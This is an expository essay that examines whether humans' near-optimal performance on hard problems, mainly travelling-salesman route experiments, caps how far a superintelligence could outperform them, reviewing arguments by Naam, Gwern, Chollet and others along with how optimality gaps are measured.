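# Does Near-Optimal Human Performance Limit How Much Better a Superintelligence Could Do?

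## The claim that people are already close to the best possible

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. How far it could exceed them depends partly on the task, because many tasks have a best possible answer that no mind can beat. On a few hard problems, researchers know that answer or nearly know it, and people's answers are only a few per cent worse. Some people therefore make the ceiling argument, which is that a superintelligence could improve on people's answers only by the few per cent that remain.

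### A small route and some vocabulary

Much of the evidence comes from route planning. The travelling salesman problem is the task of finding the shortest closed route that visits each of a set of points once. Suppose a van has to leave a depot, call at three shops and return, and the four places form a diamond with 13 km sides. The depot and one shop are at the western and eastern tips, 24 km apart, and the other two shops are at the northern and southern tips, 10 km apart. If direction does not matter, there are three possible routes. The one round the outside is 52 km long, and the two that cross the middle twice are 60 km each.

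A driver in a hurry might always go to the nearest unvisited shop. From the depot, that means driving 13 km to the northern shop, 10 km to the southern shop, 13 km to the eastern shop and 24 km home, a total of 60 km. This rule is a heuristic, a quick method that usually gives a good answer but does not guarantee the best one. Here its route is 8 km longer than the shortest one, 52 km. When the aim is to minimise a quantity such as distance, the optimality gap is the answer minus the best answer, divided by the best answer and expressed as a percentage. Here it is (60 − 52) / 52, or about 15.4 per cent.

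Anyone can list the routes through four places, but n places have (n − 1)!/2 routes, which is 181,440 for ten places and about 6 × 10¹⁶ for twenty. Good methods avoid checking every route, but the problem is still NP-hard. Nobody knows a method for any NP-hard problem that always finds the exact best answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Particular cases can still be solved. Gwern Branwen points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that solvers (specialised programs that find optimal or near-optimal answers to one kind of problem) have handled instances of up to 85,900 cities, and that by 2007 a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world was within 0.0474 per cent of the optimum. Researchers can measure how far people's routes fall short of the best because solvers give them the optimum, or something very near it, for comparison.

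### Tasks with and without headroom

Headroom is the distance between present human performance and the best performance possible on a task. Noughts and crosses has no headroom. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, notes that people can play the game optimally after a little training, so a superintelligence could do no more than draw with them. In arithmetic, according to the same entry, a computer has room to do billions of times better than people if the measure is speed. If the measure is correctness, most of that headroom vanishes, since a patient person with a pencil usually gets the sums right too. Headroom therefore depends on both the task and how it is scored.

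The wiki sorts ability within a domain into levels relative to people. These are the main ones:

| Level | Meaning | Arbital's example |
|---|---|---|
| Par-human | Sometimes beats people, sometimes loses | A home chess computer against a strong amateur, 1991 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Computer chess, 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing | Computer chess, around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | The ceiling lies far above people, or people do not understand how the machine wins | Speed at arithmetic; the first signs in Go, 2017 |
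| Optimal | Perfect for the domain | Computer checkers, 2007 |

Optimal performance is not always superhuman, since people can play some games, such as noughts and crosses, optimally. Someone who accepts the ceiling argument is in effect guessing that much of life is similar, and that the best possible performance is only slightly better than a good human's. This guess is harder to defend because, according to Arbital, ruling out strongly superhuman performance in a domain requires knowing the absolute limit on performance there.

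### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the ceiling argument has four steps:

1. On hard problems, people's optimality gaps are small.
2. No agent can do better than the optimum.
3. So a superintelligence can gain at most the gap in the quality of its answers.
4. Small gains in quality have small consequences.

This four-step form is a reconstruction. Each writer discussed in the rest of this section supplies only part of it.

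Step 2 is true by definition and step 3 is arithmetic, so no experiment could overturn either. If a person's route has a gap g, the best route shortens it by g / (1 + g) of its present length, which is always less than the gap itself. For the van driver, that is 8 km out of 60, or 13.3 per cent. This limit applies only to the quantity scored, and only while the problem stays the same. If an agent persuades one of the shops to move, it has changed the problem and the limit no longer applies.

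Steps 1 and 4 are empirical. Step 1 requires measurements, and the unmeasured problems, which include most of the important ones, must resemble the measured ones. It also depends on the baseline, the performer or method against which an advantage is measured. For example, a driver working by eye and a driver with a solver have different gaps from the best possible route. Step 4 depends on facts outside the puzzle, such as how much an edge (a small average advantage per decision over a rival) helps in a contest or over many decisions.

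### Naam's argument from complexity

Computational complexity theory describes how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used it in guest posts on Charlie Stross's blog to argue against a "hard takeoff", in which AIs design successively smarter AIs and intelligence rises almost at once. In a friendly rebuttal, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, Hertling (2014) compared the question to Drake's equation for extraterrestrial life, a series of probabilities whose values nobody knows precisely.

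In the updated version of his argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam supposes that designing intelligence is an N² problem, so that twice the intelligence takes four times the work. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage only a further 19 per cent, and the series would level off at twice the first AI's intelligence. These figures fit a rule in which each generation's improvement factor is the square root of the one before, giving 2, 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and so on. The product of all the factors after the first is 2 raised to the power ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is 2.

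Gwern criticizes an earlier wording of Naam's argument, in which the successor was only 70 per cent as intelligent as its designer. He replies that an AI could easily copy itself, which would give it a successor 100 per cent as intelligent. That objection doesn't apply to the updated figures, but his other objection, that Naam holds computing power fixed, still does. If computing power can grow, the same curve shows only that each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the last, and an AI that can get more computers need not stop where Naam's series stops.

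Even taken at face value, the model sets no ceiling near human level, since an AI that starts at twice the intelligence of its entire team and then doubles ends at four times the team's. Naam argues that runaway growth is limited by the rising difficulty of improvement, not by how close people already are to the best possible answer. He does not hold step 4 either. Smarter-than-human AI "would change our world a lot", he told the interviewer in Gizmodo's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*. His view in 2026 is similar. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, and allows that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate it. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*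 extends his case for diminishing returns to large numbers of agents working in parallel.

The claim that the consequences are small comes from Gwern's reconstruction of the argument, which he describes as "filling in the gaps" in what Naam and others wrote. In his version, most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve fall into hard complexity classes such as NP-hard, and agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others and earn only slightly greater rewards, which make little difference in the long term. So an AI that becomes the best agent has only small long-term consequences, and the arrival of AIs as a whole changes little.

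Gwern thinks the argument's logic is valid but each of its first five premises is questionable or false. Proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but in practice people settle for good answers in ordinary cases. Complexity classes also leave out constant factors, so two agents that face the same growth in difficulty can still differ by several orders of magnitude in how much they get done. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that dangerous robots would need only imperfect heuristics better than the ones evolution gave us, not a fast way to solve arbitrary NP problems. He answers the premises about small rewards by pointing to races, markets and compound growth.

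Gwern quotes Nathan Myhrvold, who argued that because some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, people working at the boundary of such problems need not fear running out of work. But Go is also computationally hard, and machines still surpassed the best players. Mathematics now looks less safe than Myhrvold supposed, too. The economist Noah Smith opens a 2026 essay on his blog, Noahpinion, with an AI model's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

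None of this refutes the ceiling argument, and part of it may support it. If approximations that take little compute come within a fraction of a per cent of the optimum on a formally intractable problem, then good heuristics leave very little room for improvement on that problem, and it is more plausible that people's own heuristics do too. Someone could drop the complexity argument entirely and still hold step 1. We can't tell from a problem's hardness alone how close people come to the optimum.

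### Chollet's ball and DragonGod's honeybee

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, comes much closer to step 1. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) asked for a definition of intelligence that allows AI systems to be compared with each other and with humans. In posts of March 2026, which Smith quotes, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, because once the ball is nearly spherical, any further improvement is marginal. He concedes that smart individuals have not quite reached the bound. He also says that machines have advantages he counts separately from intelligence, including speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but that people can mostly get these through external tools.

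In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell describes this conversion as turning experience into models that generalise, so a system is more intelligent if it needs less data before it can handle new situations. Towell names Solomonoff induction as the theoretical optimum. This idealised procedure considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. It is uncomputable, so nobody can run it next to a person and calculate the gap, as anyone can for the van driver. Chollet's "pretty damn spherical" is therefore a judgement for which the posts offer no measurement.

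Towell accepts that people are close to the bound on learning from few examples but disputes the conclusion drawn from this. He appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, that no algorithm is best across all possible problems. He argues that because evolution shaped human learning for problems of moderate size that break up into parts, people are near-optimal on the kinds of problems evolution tested but not on others. The theorem supports this less than he claims, because it averages over every possible problem, including many with no structure, and problems in the real world might mostly be the kind that suits us. Whether they are is an empirical question on which step 1 also implicitly depends.

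In *Why Do People Think Humans Are Stupid?*, the forum writer DragonGod reaches a similar conclusion without using any measure of intelligence. DragonGod suspects that the median human is qualitatively closer to an optimal bounded superintelligence (the best mind possible with finite resources) than to a honeybee. DragonGod argues that somewhere between bees and humans, minds became universal learners, able to learn anything learnable given time, motivation and aids such as pen and paper. On this view, no higher shift of that kind is possible, and the remaining differences are of degree.

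DragonGod does not claim that people are near the physical limits, since a brain runs on about 20 watts and a machine could use vastly more power. But DragonGod is still pessimistic about how much the extra power would help, expecting many useful kinds of thinking, especially search and planning, to be NP-hard or take exponential time. This relies on the complexity argument, so Gwern's objections to it apply again.

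People who replied to the post mostly objected to the word "quantitative". One pointed out that cutting a mistake rate from 5 per cent to 0.000001 per cent makes much more complex plans possible. Dave Lindbergh argued that humans built civilisations almost as soon, on an evolutionary timescale, as any creature was clever enough to do so, which suggests that we are near the minimum intelligence for the job and gives no reason to think we are near a maximum. One commenter conceded in response that people may be the dumbest universal learners, but insisted that they are universal learners all the same. That concession considerably weakens the ceiling argument, because a being that can learn everything in principle may still be far worse at every task where speed matters. A person with a pencil can do any sum a computer can do, but billions of times more slowly.

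### Smith's version, and his reasons for doubting its consequences

Smith had raised the possibility of a human plateau a year before Chollet's posts. He suggested that people may be highly specialised in a few kinds of thinking, such as finding patterns in sparse data and turning them into judgement, and may already be near the theoretical maximum there. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, who sounds superhuman on mathematics and like a fairly smart ordinary person on where to have lunch. AI may overtake Tao at mathematics but never get much better than thoughtful people at choosing where to have lunch. The example shows both the appeal of step 1 and its weakness. Nobody can calculate the best place to have lunch, so it is hard to tell whether everyone is already near the best or nobody has much idea what the best would be.

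Smith argues that performance would level off because data contain a limited amount of information and our ability to measure the world is finite. In chaotic systems, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error in the forecast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom he quotes, make a related claim about irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no forecaster could remove with the information available.

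Smith finds the hypothesis attractive partly because the world has changed so little. He thinks machines smarter than people have arrived, yet employment has held up and productivity growth is decent but not remarkable. This is weak evidence for a ceiling on intelligence. Ruxandra Teslo, whom he also quotes, blames governance and other frictions, and slow institutions would produce the same statistics whether or not machines could do much better than people. Smith himself does not rely heavily on this evidence. Introducing Naam's 2026 essay on the intelligence explosion, he writes that AI will probably soon be strongly superhuman "in most or all dimensions".

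In the essay he expects machine intelligence to matter greatly even if the ceiling on individual thinking is real. It can multiply by copying, and it may find regularities too complex for people to grasp. It could also speed up the spread of know-how that no one can write down. His example is the German glassmaker Zeiss, whose mirrors depend on a vast number of small tricks scattered among employees, many of whom do not know they are using them. An AI that took in recordings and sensor data from a whole factory could propose improvements, see which ones worked and try again. He argues that it would need to handle a great deal of data quickly, but would not need to be cleverer than the staff.

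## How close people come to the best route

The ceiling argument starts from the claim that people's solutions to hard problems are close to optimal. Psychologists have tested this in detail on the travelling salesman problem, because anyone can learn the task in a minute.

### How an experiment runs

Participants see points on a screen or paper and try to draw the shortest closed route through all of them. In the 2006 paper *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, Dry, Lee and colleagues used black dots 1.5 mm wide in a white square with 14 cm sides. Their participants joined the dots with a mouse, could delete lines, and had no time limit. The experimenters then compared each route with the best one to get its optimality gap.

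Experimental procedures vary between laboratories, and some of the differences probably affect the result. Some experimenters let people undo a line, and some tell people after each problem how far they were from the optimum. Most record only one attempt per problem, so the usual figure is for a first try by someone with little practice, often a student.

### Ten and twenty points

Much of the later work builds on two experiments that James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod published in 1996. In the first, 45 people drew routes through sets of 10 points, and in the second, 20 people drew routes through sets of 20. Both allowed at most five minutes per problem. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) reports that people's routes were on average 3.8 per cent longer than the shortest possible route for 10 points and 6.3 per cent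 longer for 20. The best route anyone drew for each problem was, on average, optimal for 10 points and 1.5 per cent too long for 20.

People did clearly better than simple rules. Always going to the nearest unvisited point gave routes that were on average 6.0 per cent longer than the best route on the 10-point problems and 11.5 per cent longer on the 20-point ones. People seem to use the overall shape of the set of points, which this rule ignores. A shortest route always visits the points on the outer edge in order and never crosses itself. Of the 455 routes in the 1996 experiments, 449 visited the outer points in order and only 11 crossed themselves.

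Bradley Best (2005), in *A Model of Fast Human Performance on a Computationally Hard Problem*, gave the same problems to new participants, who clicked on the points in turn and could not go back. Their average gap was 2.7 per cent on the 10-point set, better than the original participants, and 8.2 per cent on the 20-point set, which was worse. He also gave them random scatters, where the gaps were 1.7 per cent for 10 points, 4.1 per cent for 20 and 5.0 per cent for 30.

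On the 20-point problems from 1996, the gap between people's routes and the best route was twice as large as on random problems of the same size, and larger than on random problems with 30 points. MacGregor and Ormerod had designed the 1996 problems to test whether points inside the outer edge make a route harder to find. The gap therefore depends on how the points were chosen as well as how many there are, and a single figure for 20 points can be wrong by a factor of two.

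In one variation, Best blurred the whole display except the area around the mouse pointer, and people did no worse. Their gaps were smaller, at 0.7 per cent for 10 points and 2.7 per cent for 20, though the difference was not statistically significant. A rough impression of where all the points are seems to be enough to plan a good route.

### Repeated attempts and the best performers

People get much closer to the best route when they can try again. Acuña and Parada (2010), in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, ran an online championship, with prizes, for students at a Chilean university, using 28 problems of at most 20 points each. The game showed the gap after each attempt, and players could retry as often as they liked. The average gap was 3.9 per cent on first attempts and 1.2 per cent on last attempts.

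Acuña and Parada based these figures on only 28 of the 68 students who entered, those who came within 5 per cent of the optimum on every problem. These students drew an average of 230 routes each and practised for 2.6 hours. The 1.2 per cent figure therefore describes a persistent and perhaps unusually able minority, who were told their score each time. Still, such people can close about two-thirds of the gap by retrying.

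Acuña and Parada checked which links between points each player kept from their best route so far and which they removed. Players were much more likely to keep links that belonged to the optimal route than other links, so they were not trying routes at random. This skill faded over more attempts, and the changes became closer to random, which Acuña and Parada interpret as players running out of ideas.

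Most experiments allow no retries, so the other way to find out how good people can be is to look at the best performers. Yi, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Wisdom of the Crowds in Traveling Salesman Problems*, analysed the routes that 83 Adelaide students drew through 30 random points. On the seven problems they studied, the average gap was 5.0 per cent, and the best single student averaged 1.7 per cent. The average gap calculated from their figures is only 0.2 per cent if we take the shortest route anyone drew on each problem, but no single student did that well, because the shortest routes came from different students.

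Doing well on one problem only weakly predicts doing well on the next. Chronicle, MacGregor and colleagues (2008), in *Individual Differences in Optimization Problem Solving*, compared how far people's routes were from the best route across pairs of problems with 30 or 40 points. The correlations centred between 0.2 and 0.3, so skill at these problems is a real but weak trait, at least when people are judged by one problem at a time. The correlations tended to be higher on harder problems. A person's average over many problems is therefore a better measure of how close the best humans come.

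Yi and colleagues also combined the students' routes. For each pair of points, they counted how many students had linked them, then had a computer find the route that made the most use of popular links, without telling it where the points were. The resulting routes had an average gap of 0.8 per cent, less than half that of the best student. This figure is somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose the settings that worked best on these same problems. With the simplest settings the gap was 2.8 per cent, and 14 of the 83 students did better. Still, a team may be much harder to beat than one person, and this method combined the students' routes without any discussion between them.

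People find the shortest route much less often than they come close to it. Yi and colleagues left out three easier problems, on which 16, 30 and 41 per cent of the students drew the shortest route. On the remaining seven, students did so in only five of 581 attempts. Over all ten problems, about one attempt in eleven produced the shortest route.

### Larger problems

Dry and colleagues tested problems with up to 120 points. Each of their 40 participants solved one problem at each of twelve sizes. The average gap between their routes and the shortest ones grew with size at first, then levelled off at about 11 per cent on problems with more than 70 points. On those problems, the best route would have been about 10 per cent shorter than the average participant's.

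The true gap may be slightly larger than reported, because Dry and colleagues estimated the optimum with a heuristic, and its routes may have been a little too long.

Sajedinia, Pizlo and Hélie (2019), in *Investigating the role of the visual system*, compared people's routes with the shortest possible ones, computed with a solver called Concorde. The participants were students who earned course credit and received no feedback. With only 50 points, their routes were on average 12.6 per cent longer than the shortest, a larger gap than the one Dry's participants settled at with 70 or more.

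The table lists these results by size. Its rows are not fully independent, because Best reused the 1996 problems, Acuña and Parada took 13 of theirs from the same source, and the 30-point results in Chronicle's and Yi's rows come from the same experiment.

| Points | Source | Average gap | Best results or repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | Acuña and Parada | 3.9% on first attempt | 1.2% on last attempt |
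| 10 | MacGregor and colleagues | 3.8% | 0% for the best route on each problem |
| 10 | Best, 1996 problems | 2.7% | |
| 10 | Best, random points | 1.7% | |
| 20 | MacGregor and colleagues | 6.3% | 1.5% for the best route on each problem |
| 20 | Best, 1996 problems | 8.2% | |
| 20 | Best, random points | 4.1% | 3.1% on a repeated block (not significant) |
| 30 | Best, random points | 5.0% | |
| 30 | Yi and colleagues, seven harder problems | 5.0% | 1.7% for the best person, 0.8% for the pooled route |
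| 30 and 40 | Chronicle and colleagues | 5%, 7% and 8% for easy, medium and hard problems | |
| 50 | Sajedinia and colleagues | 12.6% | |
| 70 to 120 | Dry and colleagues | About 11% | |

People's routes are a few per cent longer than the best route on random problems with up to about 30 points, and 11 to 13 per cent longer on problems with 50 points or more. The gap stopped growing with size, at least up to 120 points. This helps the argument that near-optimal human performance limits how much better a superintelligence could do, because if the gap had kept growing, people would soon be far from the best route on large problems.

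### How reliable the ability is

An average can hide a lot of luck, so it helps to check whether a person solves the same problem the same way twice. In *The role of clustering in the efficient solution*, Marupudi, Harsch and colleagues (2021) gave 46 students the same 32 problems on two occasions, with a distracting task in between. They turned half of the problems upside down and back to front the second time. A student's two routes for the same problem shared 77 per cent of their links on average, and flipping the problem made no significant difference.

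That is reliable, but nearly a quarter of the links still differ. This may be part of why retrying helps, since a person who draws several different routes can keep the shortest.

On the first occasion, the average gap was below 10 per cent for every type of problem except the largest, which had 25 evenly spread points. Each extra point added about 0.33 percentage points to the gap. If that continued, the gap would be about 36 percentage points higher at 120 points than at 10, far above what Dry and colleagues measured. The gap therefore rises at this rate only in small problems.

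Marupudi, Harsch and colleagues (2022) think people first sort the points into clusters and then join them up one cluster at a time. In a second experiment, reported in *Use of clustering in human solutions of the traveling salesperson problem*, they asked 67 students to circle the clusters they saw in a set of points and later to draw a route through the same points. In 52 per cent of cases, the route finished each of the student's own clusters before moving to the next, which random routes almost never did.

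UC Irvine's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem*, the abstract of an October 2025 talk by Sashank Varma, a member of the same team, draws on this work to describe route-finding as a reliable cognitive ability. It states that people come within 10 per cent of the shortest route for up to 120 points, which is slightly better than Dry's own figure of about 11 per cent.

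### What solvers can do

Machines come much closer to the best route than people do, even on much larger problems. The University of Waterloo keeps a list of record exact solutions, from 49 cities in 1954 to 85,900 in 2006. In a forum discussion of a later problem, *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, one commenter notes that a heuristic found the route quickly and that the heavy computation went into proving that no shorter one exists.

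Proving that a route is the shortest is the hard part because nobody can check every route. The University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju* explains that solvers set up an easier problem whose possible answers include every genuine route and many things that are not routes. The best answer to this problem can't be longer than the shortest genuine route, so its length is a lower bound. If the bound is 99 km and someone has a route of 100 km, that route is at most about 1 per cent too long, even if nobody knows the shortest route.

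A lower bound on the length of the shortest route shows how close machines come on the world tour of 1,904,711 cities. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, updated in October 2025, reports that the best known route is at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. The lower bound dates from 2007, and the figure has barely moved since. For a tour of 71,009 places in China, *Status of National TSP Instances*, also from Waterloo, gives 0.024 per cent. The real gaps may be smaller, because the lower bounds may be too low.

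The world tour's percentage gap is more than 200 times smaller than that of Dry's participants, on nearly 16,000 times as many points. Solvers find the shortest route for problems of the sizes people have attempted by hand, so a superintelligence could not find a shorter route than a person with a solver. The few per cent of possible improvement is only over people working unaided.

### When the picture misleads or is missing

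In all of the tasks so far, the best route was the one that was shortest on the page. Sajedinia and colleagues changed this by colouring half of the 50 points red and half blue, and telling one group of participants that any move between colours counted double. Another group saw the same colours but could ignore them.

The group that could ignore the colours had an average gap of 12.7 per cent, almost the same as people who saw points of a single colour. The group whose totals included the extra penalty had an average gap of 20.7 per cent. The wider gap therefore came from a penalty that people couldn't see as distance, and not from the colours. For the second group, the best route's total would have been about 17 per cent lower than the average total.

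People adapted to some extent. The researchers also ran a computer model of the visual system that used only on-screen distance to evaluate moves. Its gap was 14.2 per cent on the ordinary problems, close to people's, but 34.5 per cent when changing colour counted double. People did much better on those problems, which suggests they have some way to reason about penalties they can't see, though it is less effective than sight.

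With the colour rule, people still have a picture that is partly right. They have no such picture in the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Suppose a rucksack holds 10 kg, and the choice is between a 6 kg item worth £66 and two 5 kg items worth £50 each. Someone who starts with the best value per kilogram takes the £66 item and has no room for either of the others. Those two are worth £100 together, so a sensible-looking rule loses about a third of the value in one step. We can't tell from the route experiments how often people would make that mistake.

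The first step of the ceiling argument is therefore well supported for small routes on a flat surface. Extending it to tasks without a picture relies on analogy unless performance on those tasks has also been measured, and a single unfamiliar rule about cost raised the gap between people's routes and the best route by more than half.

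## What a percentage above the optimum tells you

Psychologists and programmers both judge routes by the optimality gap, which *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025) calls the standard measure of solver performance. The gap works well for ranking solvers, because they all get the same problems and only their order matters. But its size depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with how well anyone planned the route. This is a problem for people who make the ceiling argument, because they take a gap of 5 per cent to mean that there is little left to gain.

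### Costs that every route shares

Suppose the cheapest route through ten stops costs £100 in fuel and a person's route costs £103, a gap of 3 per cent. If the firm also counts £20 for the driver's time at each stop, every route costs £200 more. The cheapest route then costs £300 and the person's costs £303, so the gap falls to 1 per cent, even though neither route has changed and the person still wastes £3.

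*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) proves the general rule that adding a constant to every answer's objective value never changes which answer is best. It does change the percentage gap between the best answer and the others. Multiplying every value by a positive constant changes neither the best answer nor the gap, so it makes no difference whether a firm works in kilometres or miles.

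Subtracting the same constant from every route's length makes the percentage gap bigger, and route planning has a natural constant to subtract. Every route enters and leaves each point, and the two legs at a point must total at least the distances to its two nearest neighbours. Each leg joins two points, so no route can be shorter than half the sum of those distances over all points. For a large number n of random points in a square with sides of length 1, this lower limit averages about 0.625√n. *New Bounds for the Euclidean TSP Constant* (Dong and Cao, 2026) uses it as the first term in a proof that the shortest route is at least 0.6421√n long when n is large. The paper also proves an upper limit of 0.8810√n and cites numerical studies that put the true value at about 0.7124√n.

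About 88 per cent of the shortest route is therefore unavoidable, and planning affects only the rest. The shortest route exceeds the unavoidable minimum by 0.087√n, and a route 5 per cent longer than the shortest adds about 0.036√n to that. If we count only the length above the minimum, the 5 per cent gap becomes about 41 per cent.

None of this changes the waste in pounds or kilometres, or how two people's waste compares on the same problem. If the best route costs £100, someone whose route costs £101 wastes a third as much as someone whose route costs £103, whatever the driver's time costs.

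### Choosing a baseline

You can also score a route by how much of the gap between a bad route and the best route it closes. The score then depends on which bad route you choose as the baseline.

*Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (2018) reports average route lengths for 10,000 sets of 100 random points in a square with sides of length 1. The shortest routes average 7.76. The formula for large n would give about 7.1, but the actual average is higher because many of the 100 points lie near an edge and have neighbours mostly on one side. *The random link approximation for the Euclidean traveling salesman problem* removes this effect by treating opposite edges as joined.

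Two random points in the square are on average 0.521 apart, so a route that visits all 100 points in random order is about 52.1 long. Always going to the nearest unvisited point gives a route 9.68 long, which is 24.7 per cent longer than the shortest route.

A person whose route is 5 per cent longer than the shortest travels 8.15. That person has closed 99 per cent of the gap between the random route and the shortest route, (52.1 − 8.15) / (52.1 − 7.76), and 80 per cent of the gap between the nearest-point route and the shortest route, (9.68 − 8.15) / (9.68 − 7.76).

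The table adds two better rules that build a route by inserting points one at a time wherever they add the least length. Random insertion takes the points in random order, and farthest insertion always takes the point farthest from the route so far. The last column uses a gap of 11 per cent, about what Dry and colleagues measured for people on problems of this size.

| Baseline | Length | Distance closed by a route 5% above the shortest | Distance closed by a route 11% above the shortest |
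|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 52.1 | 99% | 98% |
| Nearest unvisited point | 9.68 | 80% | 56% |
| Random insertion | 8.52 | 48% | None: the route is longer than the baseline |
| Farthest insertion | 8.35 | 34% | None: the route is longer than the baseline |

Dry's participants had different sets of points, so the last column is only a rough guide. If it is right, people do worse on problems of this size than two simple rules that a computer applied to all 10,000 problems, one in three seconds and the other in seven.

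Even a simple method scores well when measured against a random route. Always going to the nearest point closes 96 per cent of the gap between the random route and the shortest one. A route that is a fixed percentage longer than the shortest also scores higher as the number of points, n, grows, because the shortest route lengthens in proportion to √n and the random one in proportion to n. With 10,000 points, a route 25 per cent longer than the shortest would close more than 99 per cent of the gap.

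The nearest-point rule is a more sensible baseline, but scores measured against it can vary widely between problems. On MacGregor and Ormerod's 10-point problems, people closed only about 37 per cent of the gap between the rule's route and the shortest one, and on the 20-point problems about 45 per cent. On one 180-city problem in *k-RNN* (2018), the rule's route was 355.9 per cent longer than the shortest, so anyone within 5 per cent of the optimum would have closed almost 99 per cent of the gap.

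Theorists sometimes avoid the choice by measuring from the worst possible answer. *A 3/4 Differential Approximation Algorithm for Traveling Salesman Problem* (Amano and Makino, 2020) uses the differential approximation ratio, which is (worst − answer) / (worst − best). The best answer scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Costs shared by every answer cancel out. If the worst route through the ten stops costs £250 in fuel, the person's £103 route scores (250 − 103) / (250 − 100) = 0.98, with or without the £200 for the driver's time.

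This ratio can reverse the impression a percentage gives. The van driver who always went to the nearest shop had a gap of 15.4 per cent. But only three routes were possible, and the driver's tied for the longest, so it would score 0.

Amano and Makino illustrate the problem with two tasks that are really the same. Suppose a museum with 1,000 junctions wants a guard at at least one end of every corridor. The best plan needs 900 guards and the curator's plan uses 950, which is 5.6 per cent more. But the best plan leaves 100 junctions free for exhibits, and the curator's leaves only half as many. A fast method can always keep the number of guards within twice the minimum, but no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the greatest number of free junctions unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most experts believe that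 P and NP differ.

The differential ratio also has a weakness, because it compares each route with the worst possible one, which no driver would consider. For 100 random points, the worst route is even longer than a random one, so almost any sensible route scores above 0.95. This makes the ratio a poor scale for deciding whether people are close to a ceiling, though it works well for proving theorems.

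### How many routes are better

There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes through twenty points, so if only one in a billion is shorter than yours, about 60 million are shorter.

Kühn, Osthus and Patel (2014), in *A domination algorithm for {0,1}-instances of the travelling salesman problem*, measure a method by the share of all routes that are no better than the one it finds. They point out that a method can do well on this measure and badly on the percentage above the optimum, or the reverse. Nicos Christofides's method never returns a route more than 50 per cent longer than the shortest, provided that going direct is never longer than going via a third place. But a formula they quote implies that, in some 20-point problems that meet this condition, all but at most 3.6 million of the 6 × 10¹⁶ routes are shorter than the one it finds. Nearly every route in those problems must therefore be within 50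 per cent of the shortest.

A small gap also doesn't mean that someone has nearly found the best route. In *Scaling and Universality in Continuous Length Combinatorial Optimization*, Aldous and Percus asked how much longer a route must be if a given share of its legs differ from those of the best route. They found the best routes for 100 random sets of 512 points in each of two, three and four dimensions, then looked for short routes that avoided some of the best route's legs. The minimum extra length grew roughly as the cube of the share of legs that differed, so halving that share cuts the minimum to about an eighth.

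In a simpler model, where the distances are random numbers and near neighbours are about 1 apart, a route could differ from the shortest in 13 per cent of its legs and be only 0.009 longer per city. This fits what Marupudi and colleagues found when they tested students twice on the same problems. The students often drew two different routes that were both close to the shortest.

If only length matters, the cube rule supports the ceiling argument. Many of the routes shorter than a good one may be only slightly shorter, and a superintelligence that found the shortest would save little. The rule matters more when someone needs the optimal route itself, because a person's route may be only slightly longer than the optimal one and still differ substantially from it.

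### Where close answers are hard to get

Route planning on a flat surface is unusually easy to approximate. In the late 1990s Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently showed that a polynomial-time method can get as close to the shortest route as anyone likes. *A Linear Time Gap-ETH-Tight Approximation Scheme for Euclidean TSP* (Mömke and Zhou, 2024) gives a version whose running time is proportional to the number of points but grows exponentially as the permitted gap above the shortest length shrinks. If it took exactly 2^(1/ε) steps per point for a permitted gap ε, a gap of 5 per cent would need about a million steps per point and a gap of 1 per cent about 10³⁰. Mömke and Zhou also show that no method can improve much on this growth if a common conjecture in complexity theory is true.

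These figures are for a guarantee that covers every possible set of points. Solvers such as Concorde have no guaranteed running time, but they find the exact optimum for ordinary problems of this size in a fraction of a second.

Guarantees are weaker when the distances no longer come from a flat map, but one still exists if going direct is never longer than going via a third place. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) gives a short proof. The shortest network of roads that connects all the points can't be longer than the best route, because the best route with one leg removed also connects them all. Travelling along every road in the network once in each direction, skipping places already visited, therefore gives a route at most twice as long as the best. Christofides's refinement lowers the limit to one and a half times the best.

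Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, proved that for distances of this kind it is NP-hard to guarantee a route at most 1/110 (about 0.9 per cent) longer than the best. The previous record was 1/116. An AI system's search produced part of the proof.

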